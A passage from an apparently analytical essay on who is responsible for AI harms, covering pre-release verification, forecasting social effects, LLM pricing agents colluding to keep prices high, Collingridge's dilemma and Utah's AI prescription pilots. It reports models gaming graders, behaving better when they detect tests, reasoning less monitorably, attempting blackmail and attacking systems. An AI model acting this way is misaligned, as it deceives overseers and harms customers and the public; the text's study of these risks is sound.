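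Written reasoning may become less informative even without such mistakes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, now puts more effort into monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

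Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gives no failure rate, but this general judgement fits what Kutasov and colleagues found in the same company's models. Their advice data shows that training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but a developer cannot assume that it has.

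### Choosing a goal and verifying behaviour

According to the upstream argument, people who set objectives control that choice and know what they chose. Even so, they may not know how the trained system will behave. A developer can choose a goal before training starts, but cannot finish verifying the system's behaviour until there is a system to test. Verification requires evidence that the system does what it should in the situations it will meet, including ones unlike its training.

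This weakens the claim that choosing a good goal is enough, but it does not excuse developers, because they also choose the training data, the graders, the tests and when to release the system. In most of the experiments above, a different choice by developers changed what the model did. A restaurant that picks a safe recipe for chicken still has to check that the chicken is cooked, and is responsible if it isn't.

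Developers also know more than they once did. Before anyone had seen an agent run past the coin it was trained to collect, its designers might have said the failure surprised them. A company that trains a language model today can read several accounts of models learning to satisfy graders or behaving well only in familiar tests. It can foresee faults of this kind, though it may be unable to predict the particular one. If it trains on every test it has, it adds to its own ignorance, because it has no test left to check whether the training carried over.

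Developers share the duty to verify with the businesses that deploy their models. If a developer tested a model only in conversation and a business connects it to its payroll system, the business has put it in a new situation and needs evidence of how the model behaves there. The developer may not have that evidence.

### If no developer can verify enough

A sceptic might reply that nobody can yet meet such a duty. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action by itself.

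Part of the difficulty is that tests can miss rare failures. If a model fails in one situation in 1,000, its chance of passing 3,000 independent tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A developer whose model passes them all can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But at a rate just below that, a service handling ten million requests a day would still fail nearly 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which is false if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

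If the sceptic is right, developers cannot have a duty to guarantee good behaviour, since a duty should be achievable. A developer who tested carefully would not be to blame just because they missed one fault. Some philosophers would call this situation a control gap, because the system is under less control than it should be.

However, when developers decide whether to release a model, they know that they cannot verify how it will behave. A drug company that cannot tell whether a new medicine damages the liver has no duty to do the impossible, but it has a duty not to sell the medicine as though the question were settled. Likewise, a developer can already keep a model away from tasks where an undetected fault would be disastrous, limit what it can do without a person's approval, and tell customers what the tests did not cover. Some precautions have to start before release, because models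 can do harm during testing. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems among the recent misconduct of Claude and other models, and one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated took place in a British government test.

Taken to its limit, the sceptic's view would forbid releasing any current model, because nobody can fully verify how any of them behaves. That seems too strict. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under the name evhub. Employers also hire strangers whose conduct they cannot verify, and usually wait before giving them access to anything valuable. Employers have less at stake, though, because one employee's bad habit affects one workplace, while a model's faults are present in every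 copy.

The evidence a developer needs should therefore depend on how much harm a fault could do and whether anyone could undo it. A modest set of tests might justify letting a model draft letters that a clerk reads before posting, but not letting it pay invoices overnight with nobody checking.

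## Which social and economic effects can be foreseen

Tests before release can show how a model drafts a letter or handles an invoice. They reveal much less about what happens when millions of people and thousands of competing firms use it and adjust to one another. Some of these effects are still predictable, so the upstream argument's assumption that nobody can reliably predict them is too sweeping. Random events are often predictable in aggregate. People's reactions are harder to predict, but they follow patterns that researchers can sometimes measure. Even harms that arise only when several systems interact can become foreseeable once someone has studied the interaction in an experiment.

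### Chance in large numbers

Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer each time someone uses it, and it is used a billion times a year. The expected number of harmful answers is 1,000 a year. If one harmful answer makes another neither more nor less likely, the standard deviation is about the square root of 1,000, or 32. The total would be between 968 and 1,032 in roughly two years out of three, and would exceed 1,100 about once in a thousand years.

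The company can plan for about 1,000 harms a year by staffing a helpline, buying insurance, or working out what it would cost to halve the rate. It may also have a good defence for launching the chatbot, as a health service does when it offers a vaccine that makes a few people seriously ill. But because the company can foresee the harms, its defence has to be that the benefits justify them.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue of software. When a pharmacist misreads the name of a new drug, the pharmacist in the next town usually reads it correctly. A model that misreads the name may do so for every pharmacist who asks. If a fault appears in one year out of 100 and harms 100,000 people when it does, the average is still 1,000 a year, but the company has a perfect record in the other 99 years.

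Much weaker links between failures also matter. If there are *n* uses, each with a probability *p* of harm, and the correlation between any two uses is *r*, then:

variance of the total = *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

A correlation of 0 means that failures are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always happen together. With a billion uses, a correlation of one in a million makes the part in square brackets about 1,001. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it rises from 32 to about 1,000. A correlation too small to notice by comparing pairs of conversations therefore changes the forecast from "1,000, give or take 32" to "1,000, give or take 1,000".

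A company can still foresee that its failures will tend to come in bursts, because it sends the same model to everyone. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o changed the answers that a very large number of people received within days. Preparing for bursts rather than a steady trickle could mean, for example, setting up a helpline that can handle 100,000 callers in one week instead of three a day.

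### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction can change what people do. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call a prediction's influence on its own target "performativity". Some predictions are self-fulfilling. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A prediction can also be self-negating, as when a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers switch to it and fill it up.

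The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that statistics and economic theory could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can come true if people's response to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

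An election illustrates their reasoning. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and the forecast sways some voters. The true share cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 per cent or higher than a forecast of 100 per cent. As the forecast moves smoothly from 0 to 100, the true share therefore goes from being at or above it to being at or below it, and at some point the two must be equal. A pollster who publishes that number will be right, even though publishing it changed the result.

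The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Companies usually look for it by deploying a model, collecting data on what people do, retraining the model and repeating the process. In an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which this process stabilizes, chiefly that the data must not change too much when the model does. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a version simple enough to follow with a pocket calculator.

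Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video. Suppose people would watch for 10 minutes if the prediction had no influence. Each predicted minute also adds *b* minutes of actual watching, because the platform gives a more prominent place to videos with high predictions. The platform retrains on what people watched, so:

new forecast = 10 + *b* × last forecast

The table starts from a forecast of zero.

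| Rounds of retraining | Forecast if *b* = 0.5 | Forecast if *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 259.6 |

When *b* is 0.5, the forecast's distance from 20 halves every round, and it settles at 20 because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. When *b* is 1.2, each increase is 1.2 times the one before, so the forecast grows without limit. On a real platform something would stop the growth, since visitors' time is limited, but the equation doesn't include what that would be. The forecast settles if *b* is between −1 and 1. A negative *b* describes the quiet road. With *b* at −0.5, the forecasts run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.7.

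The settled forecast of 20 minutes is perfectly accurate, but half of those minutes exist only because the platform promoted the video. Managers who checked only the accuracy would think they had discovered what people like. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between predicting well by learning people's existing behaviour and predicting well by steering people towards behaviour that suits the predictions. They compare the settled state to an echo chamber, because the data that the model helped to create never contradict it.

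A company can find out how strong its own influence is after two rounds of retraining. In Hardt's model, this strength, *b*, is the size of one change in the forecast divided by the size of the change before it. When the forecast goes from 0 to 10 and then to 22 minutes, the changes are 10 and 12, so *b* is 1.2. The company would know that it had a runaway loop when the forecast was 22 minutes, long before it reached 260.

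The company could also stabilize its forecasts by penalizing large ones. Hardt proves that a big enough penalty works however strong the positive feedback is. For example, a penalty that halves every new forecast changes the formula from 10 + 1.2 × the last forecast to 5 + 0.6 × the last forecast, which settles at 12.5 minutes. This stops the forecasts from growing without limit but makes them too low, since people will watch for 25 minutes.

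So feedback alone does not make an effect unpredictable. Hardt's method requires feedback that stays the same from one round to the next. Hardt points out that if people's habits or the platform's rivals change in the meantime, the ratio of two changes no longer isolates *b*. The model also covers only minutes watched. Finding out whether those minutes come out of sleep, homework or other television would require asking people.

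### Patterns and cases

The economist Friedrich Hayek had a more general reason for doubting that anyone can design a society, and Mökander (2021) applies his argument to AI in *On the Limits of Design*. Hayek distinguished between two kinds of order. Somebody constructs a made order, or *taxis*, such as a railway timetable. A spontaneous order, or *cosmos*, such as a language, emerges from the actions of many people and has no overall purpose. In his terms, a news feed's ranking program is a made order, but the readers, writers and advertisers who use the feed form a spontaneous one.

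Mökander argues that feedback in complex systems makes it difficult to predict the effects of even well-meant interventions. The knowledge a designer would need is scattered among people the designer has never met. The more complex the system, the more the result depends on circumstances nobody knows about. Mökander therefore dismisses the idea of programming good ethics into AI as too simplistic.

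But Hayek thought people could predict the general pattern of a spontaneous order, even if they could not predict particular cases. He defined an order as an arrangement in which knowing some of the parts lets people form correct expectations about the rest. People can safely expect teenagers to have new slang next year, for example, but cannot predict the words. Mökander likewise rejects a policy of leaving everything alone. People will never foresee all the unintended consequences of AI, but they can still tell that some options are better than others and take steps to reduce the risks.

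A person may foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular harm that occurs, and this distinction matters for responsibility. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the kind is described. Almost any product might hurt someone, so if foreseeing that were enough, every harm would be foreseeable. No harm would be foreseeable if the prediction had to be as specific as "a crowd will burn down the shop on the corner in March."

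An effect can reasonably be called foreseeable if it can be described specifically enough to suggest a precaution. "Rumours about crimes will spread faster if the feed rewards comments" is specific enough, because it gives the team a reason to treat such posts differently or to lower the weight on comments. The team can also check this prediction, since it could turn out to be false. "The feed may affect society" is too vague to suggest a precaution or to be checked.

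### A social network of simulated users

Live-feed experiments largely miss how users respond to one another. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small artificial platform with 500 users, each simulated by a language model. The users' ages, incomes, religions and political views came from a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. The researchers ran the simulation five times.

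The simulated users split into partisan camps without being told to. About 8 per cent of follows crossed party lines. The most popular tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes that other researchers had suggested, in stronger forms than a real company would be likely to adopt.

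| Change to the platform | What improved | What worsened or stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, not popular ones | Attention spread much more evenly | Partisan users gained influence; parties stayed apart |
| Less prominence for widely reposted posts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly | Parties stayed apart; partisan influence unchanged |
| More posts from the other party | Very little | Users still engaged mainly with their own side |
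| More posts showing empathy and reasoning | Partisan users lost influence; slightly more follows across parties | Attention more concentrated |
| Hidden counts of followers and reposts | Very little | Parties stayed apart; users followed and reposted more |
| Hidden biographies | Very little | Parties stayed apart; attention slightly more concentrated |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, and may stem from how people repost things and then follow whoever they discover. The setup does not quite support this, because half of each user's timeline in the basic version consisted of popular posts by strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. The version that showed the newest posts first is a better test, and its results are mixed. The parties stayed as far apart as before, so the separation did not depend on promoting popular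 posts. But the most-followed user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203, so popularity ranking caused much of the inequality.

A newer simulation, *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, 2026), has a cleaner starting point, a network in which posts reached only the author's existing contacts. The study then added recommendations, either by creating new contacts or by showing posts to additional people. Opinions generally ended up further apart and more extreme with recommendations than without, by up to 0.12 on scales from 0 to 1. This study measured simulated users' opinions, while Larooij and Törnberg measured whom simulated users followed, so both results could be right.

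It is hard to say how far these results apply to people, because language models have learned from a great deal of writing about echo chambers. A model asked to play a 58-year-old churchgoing Republican may produce a caricature, and the simulation would then partly repeat what people already believe about social media. Larooij and Törnberg found the same broad patterns with two other language models, but those models learned from similar writing. They call their results a starting point for further work, which seems right.

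The parties separated strongly in all five basic runs. The correlation between partisanship and followers was between 0.12 and 0.14 in four of these runs but only 0.01 in the other, although the settings were the same. Promoting empathy raised the proportion of follows that crossed party lines from about 8 to about 13 per cent, but one of the basic runs had reached 13 per cent with no intervention. Of these patterns, a platform could count on only the separation of the parties, even inside the simulation.

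Four of the six changes altered what the feed promoted, which is close to changing its objective, and each left at least one of the problems in place. On this evidence, a better objective would help with some problems, perhaps while making others worse, and would do little about people's preference for their own side. A team that plans to put the newest posts first can now foresee that partisan accounts may gain influence. The evidence is too weak to expect this, but it is a reason to measure partisan influence after the switch.

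### Prices that rise without an agreement

The evidence about pricing software is stronger, partly because the experiments rely less on stand-ins. A language model that sets prices in an experiment is doing the same task it would do for a shop, and only the customers are artificial, whereas a model that plays a voter is imitating a person.

Suppose two shops sell similar goods. If each keeps cutting its price to win customers from the other, they end up at the competitive price, where neither would gain from a further cut. A single owner of both shops would charge the higher, monopoly price. Two separate owners can get close to that price without speaking, as long as each expects a price cut to start a price war. Say each shop earns £10 a day at the high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns £16 for one day, after which the rival retaliates and both earn £5 a day. The shop that cut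 its price gains £6 on the first day but loses £5 on each later day, so by the third day it is worse off. An owner who cares about the whole year's earnings, rather than just today's, will therefore keep the price high.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs could learn this for themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how well each price has paid in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through prices. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate sessions. The researchers measured the result as follows:

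profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

On average, the programs gained between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, depending on how they learned. For shops that would earn £5 in competition and £10 under a monopoly, that means between £8.50 and £9.50. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old level. This pattern was highly regular, but the two programs settled on the same unchanging price in only a little over a quarter of sessions. In the rest, they charged different prices, went round in cycles, or did both.

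At the time there was good reason not to worry much. With typical settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to stabilize, which would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day.

Language models removed this obstacle because they come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of pricing agents based on GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Both sets included the goal of maximising long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. The first set added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while the second added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level in both cases, but the first set led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

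The agents also wrote plans for themselves, so the researchers could test why prices stayed high. They went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. The new price was higher by about 5 per cent of the gap between the monopoly price and the product's cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by a similar amount. Fear of a price war, or at least text expressing that fear, was therefore part of the reason prices stayed high. Fish and colleagues later found that their main results also held for GPT-5.2.

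Other models have not always set prices as high. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the wording about profitability, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent exceeded the monopoly price. With the wording about lower prices, the average price fell below the competitive level.

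How far AI agents raise prices also depends on the mix of competitors. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two similar, patient agents charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10 per cent when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about the other's prices. When an agent competed against a Q-learning program, the excess was between 2 and 8 per cent. A difference in size between the two language models hardly mattered, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller did not reduce the excess, which was 36 per cent with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

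Sameness is a risk here, as it was with the faulty model that misleads every pharmacist, but in this case the reason is that similar agents find it easier to settle on a high price together. There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing algorithms increased profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

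### What decided the price

In the newest of these experiments, a profit objective and a capable model were not enough to determine the outcome. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer, so the pressure to undercut is as strong as possible. They connected language models to this market in different ways. In one arrangement, the model saw the full record of past prices, including its rival's, and chose a new price every round. In another, it worked from summaries and only occasionally issued a set of probabilities from which a computer drew the prices. Two agents with the first arrangement kept prices high, whereas prices drifted down to around the competitive level when both agents had the second.

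The researchers then changed one feature at a time, in a market with less extreme competition. Whether the model gave a single price or a set of probabilities made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with summaries, lowered prices the most, though the size of the effect varied a lot between runs. At least 96 per cent of the models' written notes discussed the rival when the models had full records and could see the rival's prices, compared with no more than 6 per cent when they had summaries and the prices were hidden.

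One run shows how quickly a language model can exploit what it sees. The model's opponent was a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after failing to sell. From the third round, the model copied the program's price. Equal prices split the customers evenly, which counted as a sale, so the program kept raising its price and the model kept matching it. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21 and stayed there.

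A better objective would, in a narrow sense, have prevented the high prices. When Keppo and colleagues told both agents to maximize only immediate profit, prices were roughly competitive, and the Q-learning programs also came close to competing when Calvano and colleagues made them short-sighted. But a seller who wants to be in business next year has no reason to choose that objective. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the agents are directly aligned because they do what their operators want, even though customers lose. Changing the objective could therefore benefit society, but on the face of it would not benefit the person who chooses it.

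Adding a moral instruction to the objective also has limits. Garra put a warning about high prices into the agents' instructions, which reduced the problem but did not end it. Deducting expected damages from an agent's profits when it overcharged worked better and brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another seller that set its prices at random worked best. None of these experiments was large, and Garra calls the evidence preliminary.

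A long-run profit objective does not always lead to high prices either. Bichler and colleagues also tested an older learning method that explicitly maximises its total reward over time, and it moved towards competitive prices in five of the seven markets they tried. The objective contributes to the harm, but in their experiments the information an agent received about its rivals also mattered a great deal. Whoever connects the model to the shop's data often decides what information it receives, long after the developer has finished training it. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions could miss the problem.

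### Foreseeable to whom

For several years before language models could set prices, economists had worried that pricing algorithms might learn to collude on their own. In 2020 Timo Klein listed the practical obstacles to such collusion, such as the long learning period, and added that progress in AI might remove them "sooner than we might expect". Fish and colleagues quote this and say their results confirm it.

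The case shows that an effect can become foreseeable in stages. A retailer who installed a self-learning pricing program in 2010 could hardly have known that it might learn to keep prices high. By 2020, specialists had good reason to think this possible but could reasonably doubt that it would happen in a real market. Today, a company that sells pricing agents based on language models can read several experiments in which such agents learned to keep prices high within 300 rounds.

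A company can foresee a pattern in prices but not the exact prices. The experimental markets are simple, with a handful of sellers and demand that follows a formula. Bichler and colleagues note that economic theory describes which prices could last in a repeated contest, from competitive to nearly monopolistic, but does not predict which of them a given set of programs will reach. Nobody can predict what an AI agent will charge for tulips next spring, but a vendor can foresee that prices are more likely to rise if it sells the same agent to every florist in town and shows each agent the others' prices. That prediction passes the test of suggesting a precaution, because the vendor could hide those prices or test the agents against one another before selling them.

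Fish and colleagues imagine merchants with no wish to overcharge anyone, who ask a chatbot whether it would collude if it set their prices. When the researchers asked ChatGPT this, it replied that it would not. If all the merchants accept that answer, prices may rise even though each of them acted in good faith. Whether an effect is foreseeable therefore depends on what a person in that role can be expected to find out. A merchant such as a florist can't be expected to read economics papers, but a software company with a research department can, and it may be at fault if it doesn't.

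Research can also alter the behaviour it describes. Language models learn from public documents, including articles about how pricing agents avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may learn to avoid price wars from such articles, possibly including their own paper. A study that warns of high prices could then make them more likely, unless the people it warns act first.

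## Correcting effects after release

People might control some effects of AI without predicting them, by noticing what goes wrong and changing the system or its surroundings. A thermostat works without a weather forecast because it measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. Similarly, a company that sells pricing agents would not have to predict the price of tulips next spring, provided somebody watched the prices and could change the agents.

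A thermostat works because its readings are reliable, the boiler responds, and rooms cool slowly. With AI, reliable evidence of a system's effects on society may take years to arrive, and by then the system may be hard to change.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known statement of this difficulty comes from Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, which Genus and Stirling quote. People can control a technology while it is new, but they cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time they can see those consequences, "control has become costly and slow".

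The dilemma is a problem for both sides of the debate about where to put ethical effort. When the executive chooses clicks as the objective for the news feed, changing it would take an afternoon, but nobody has any evidence of what the feed will do to local journalism. Five years later there may be plenty of evidence, but by then the newspaper has retrained its editors, advertisers have built campaigns around the feed, and the company's investors expect the revenue. The upstream argument relies on control that people have before they know how to use it, and by the time they gain the knowledge that the downstream argument relies on, much of that control has gone.

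History contradicts a literal reading of the dilemma, under which no technology could be controlled. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Some technologies were new but did harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of engine still emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators did not have to wait for the damage. Others, such as civil aviation, were complex and hard to analyse, but a few competent organisations ran them and built in several layers of protection.

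The same article finds that control is harder when a risk depends heavily on how people respond to an innovation, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore likely to be worse for a chatbot that millions of people use for many purposes than for an AI system that inspects welds in one factory.

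### Decisions that are easy to undo

Collingridge based his remedy on the assumption that people will make mistakes. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thought that nobody could fully justify a decision about a new technology in advance, and that it was better to make decisions whose errors would be easy to find and correct.

Collingridge described several qualities that make mistakes easier to correct. A decision has a low control cost if it is cheap to put right. A technology is insensitive to error if people can discover and fix a mistake quickly, and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly. Keeping options open means maintaining alternatives so that nobody depends on a single technology. He distrusted projects with long lead times, huge units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the American space shuttle, and thought people should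 avoid decisions they could not take in small steps.

Flexibility usually costs something. Suppose a hospital can buy diagnostic software on a ten-year contract that would save it £10 million, or on a monthly contract that would save it £8 million over the same period. If the software turns out to be harmful and the hospital stops using it at once, leaving the long contract costs £5 million and leaving the monthly one costs £100,000. With a probability *p* that the software is harmful, the expected savings in millions of pounds are:

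long contract = 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*

monthly contract = 8(1 − *p*) − 0.1*p*

The monthly contract is better if *p* is above about 29 per cent. Collingridge would have objected to this calculation because he thought it was misleading to put a probability on ignorance, and the hospital may well have no basis for choosing between 10 per cent and 40 per cent. But the hospital can read the cost of leaving in the contract. His approach is practical because people often know how hard a decision would be to reverse even when they have no idea whether they will need to reverse it.

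He also described a trap called the "hedging circle", which resembles the case of the video platform whose forecasts create their own audience. Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build more power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which seems to prove the planners right. Monitoring would not reveal the mistake, because the figures match the forecast.

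*Radical Optionality* proposes a present-day version of the remedy for governments rather than technologies. It argues that, because nobody knows what very powerful AI systems will be able to do, governments should build up the institutions they would need in a broad range of scenarios. This addresses the later half of the dilemma, because governments could then exert control faster once they have the knowledge.

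Reversibility does little, though, for people who have no say in whether a decision is reversed. Readers and the newspaper cannot change a company's feed, even if the company could do so overnight. Genus and Stirling make this criticism of Collingridge. He wanted continuing public debate and wrote of interest groups "sharing power, each having a veto", but he did not explain how to decide in advance who counts as affected, or how people without power would gain influence over those who have it.

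Collingridge saw that experts could obstruct correction. In the 1930s, for example, the findings of one leading authority on environmental lead came to determine the limit for safe exposure, and that limit was wrong. An error persists if the people responsible for monitoring are the ones who would have to admit it. Genus and Stirling conclude that the qualities Collingridge valued need the support of democratic institutions, which is a larger requirement than being able to leave a contract cheaply.

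### Defences in the place of use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest recent case for putting defences downstream, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades, rather than a new species that might escape human control. They have restated the argument several times since.

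Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse misuse can never be the main defence, largely because a request often doesn't reveal how the result will be used. Suppose someone asks a language model for a persuasive e-mail to the employees of a company. The e-mail could be marketing or phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords. Even a phisher's request looks harmless, because the attacker's own software combines the e-mail with names from social media and a fake login page. Refusing every such request to avoid helping the attacker would make the model useless to honest marketers. Spam filters, browsers that block fake sites and better-trained staff work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

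They call the general policy resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to deal with harm. It includes measures taken before anything goes wrong, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and technical expertise in government. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on publishing models. Nonproliferation gives control to governments and developers, whereas resilience usually gives it to the businesses and people who use AI. If everybody relies on a few approved models, they argue, one leak or one shared flaw can make the whole defence fail.

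This downstream argument is stronger than the case for merely reacting to harm. It is also partly an upstream argument, since somebody has to pay for the filters and early warnings before the attack. Its defenders acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging companies to publish their models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make an uncontrollable superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready to change course.

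Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded more. In May 2026 they replied to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal at all. Thompson thinks that AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. The reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accepts that attackers do not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI, and that earlier transitions were painful. When computer worms were new, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience, but they admit that it requires many public bodies to cooperate and spend money, which the American federal government does badly.

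In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct unless a discontinuity intervened, such as AI systems that improve themselves. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling for "dramatic institutional change" and announcing a research organisation to study it. They called resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and wrote that it "must become central". They have therefore kept the policy but dropped any suggestion that society will adapt comfortably by default.

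### Prescriptions by stages in Utah

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to give an AI system consequential decisions only after it had performed reliably in less critical work. Utah has made this sequence a procedure. In October 2026 the state began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

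*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which physicians supervise the AI less closely as the number of patients grows. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

Approving a prescription in advance can protect the patient. Reviewing it afterwards can still help that patient, but only once it has gone out. Checking a weekly sample mostly protects future patients, because it shows whether the system is getting worse but leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected. Loosening supervision in these stages makes sense for acne creams because a patient who reacts badly can usually stop using the cream.

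Like tests before release, the early stages will catch common faults but can miss rare ones. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 20, the chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 patients is over 99 per cent. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is about 10 per cent for the first 100 patients and 39 per cent for the first 500. Suppose the system then treats 20,000 people, makes 20 such mistakes, and physicians check a tenth of the cases. They should find about two of the mistakes, and have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. Physicians will probably discover the fault eventually, but by then about 18 people will have had a bad prescription that no physician checked.

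Even those figures hold only if a physician can recognise the mistake from the record. If a patient forgot to mention another medicine, the prescription may look sensible. The stages also need a limit on how many errors are acceptable, because reaching the 100th patient is not by itself a reason to relax supervision.

In an earlier Utah pilot, people disagreed about that kind of decision. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the pilot's stages.

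| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renewing a prescription | Issuing a first prescription for acne |
| Physician approves in advance | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Random sample of about 10% | Every decision up to the 500th patient, then a weekly sample |

Doctronic has to pass a longer initial stage, but its mistakes could do more harm. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) points out that a renewal often requires someone to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, a blood test is overdue or a new medicine interacts with the old one. In April, the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed its letter. The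 next day, the Utah Department of Commerce thanked them for their expertise and sought to address their concerns in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). By October, Utah had added clinical pilots and brought in outside evaluators, according to the department's *Commerce News & Announcements* (2026).

The board had medical knowledge and used it early, while the pilot was small, but it could only recommend suspension. Genus and Stirling's complaint about Collingridge applies here, because the arrangement can be reversed, but not by the people most worried about it. The outside evaluators are an improvement, because neither the companies nor the officials who approved the pilots should be the only judges of how they are going.

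Utah has nonetheless kept its decision easy to reverse. The Department of Commerce calls the pilots 12-month tests, not endorsements, and the governing statute, which FindLaw reproduces in *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, lets the state immediately remove a company that breaks the rules. The statute also says that the state is not responsible for any losses, so patients who are harmed would have to seek compensation from someone else.

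### arXiv's two-paper limit

Researchers started writing papers with AI without anyone running a pilot first. arXiv, a free website where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, had to adapt to a change that other people had made. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, a limit it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026).

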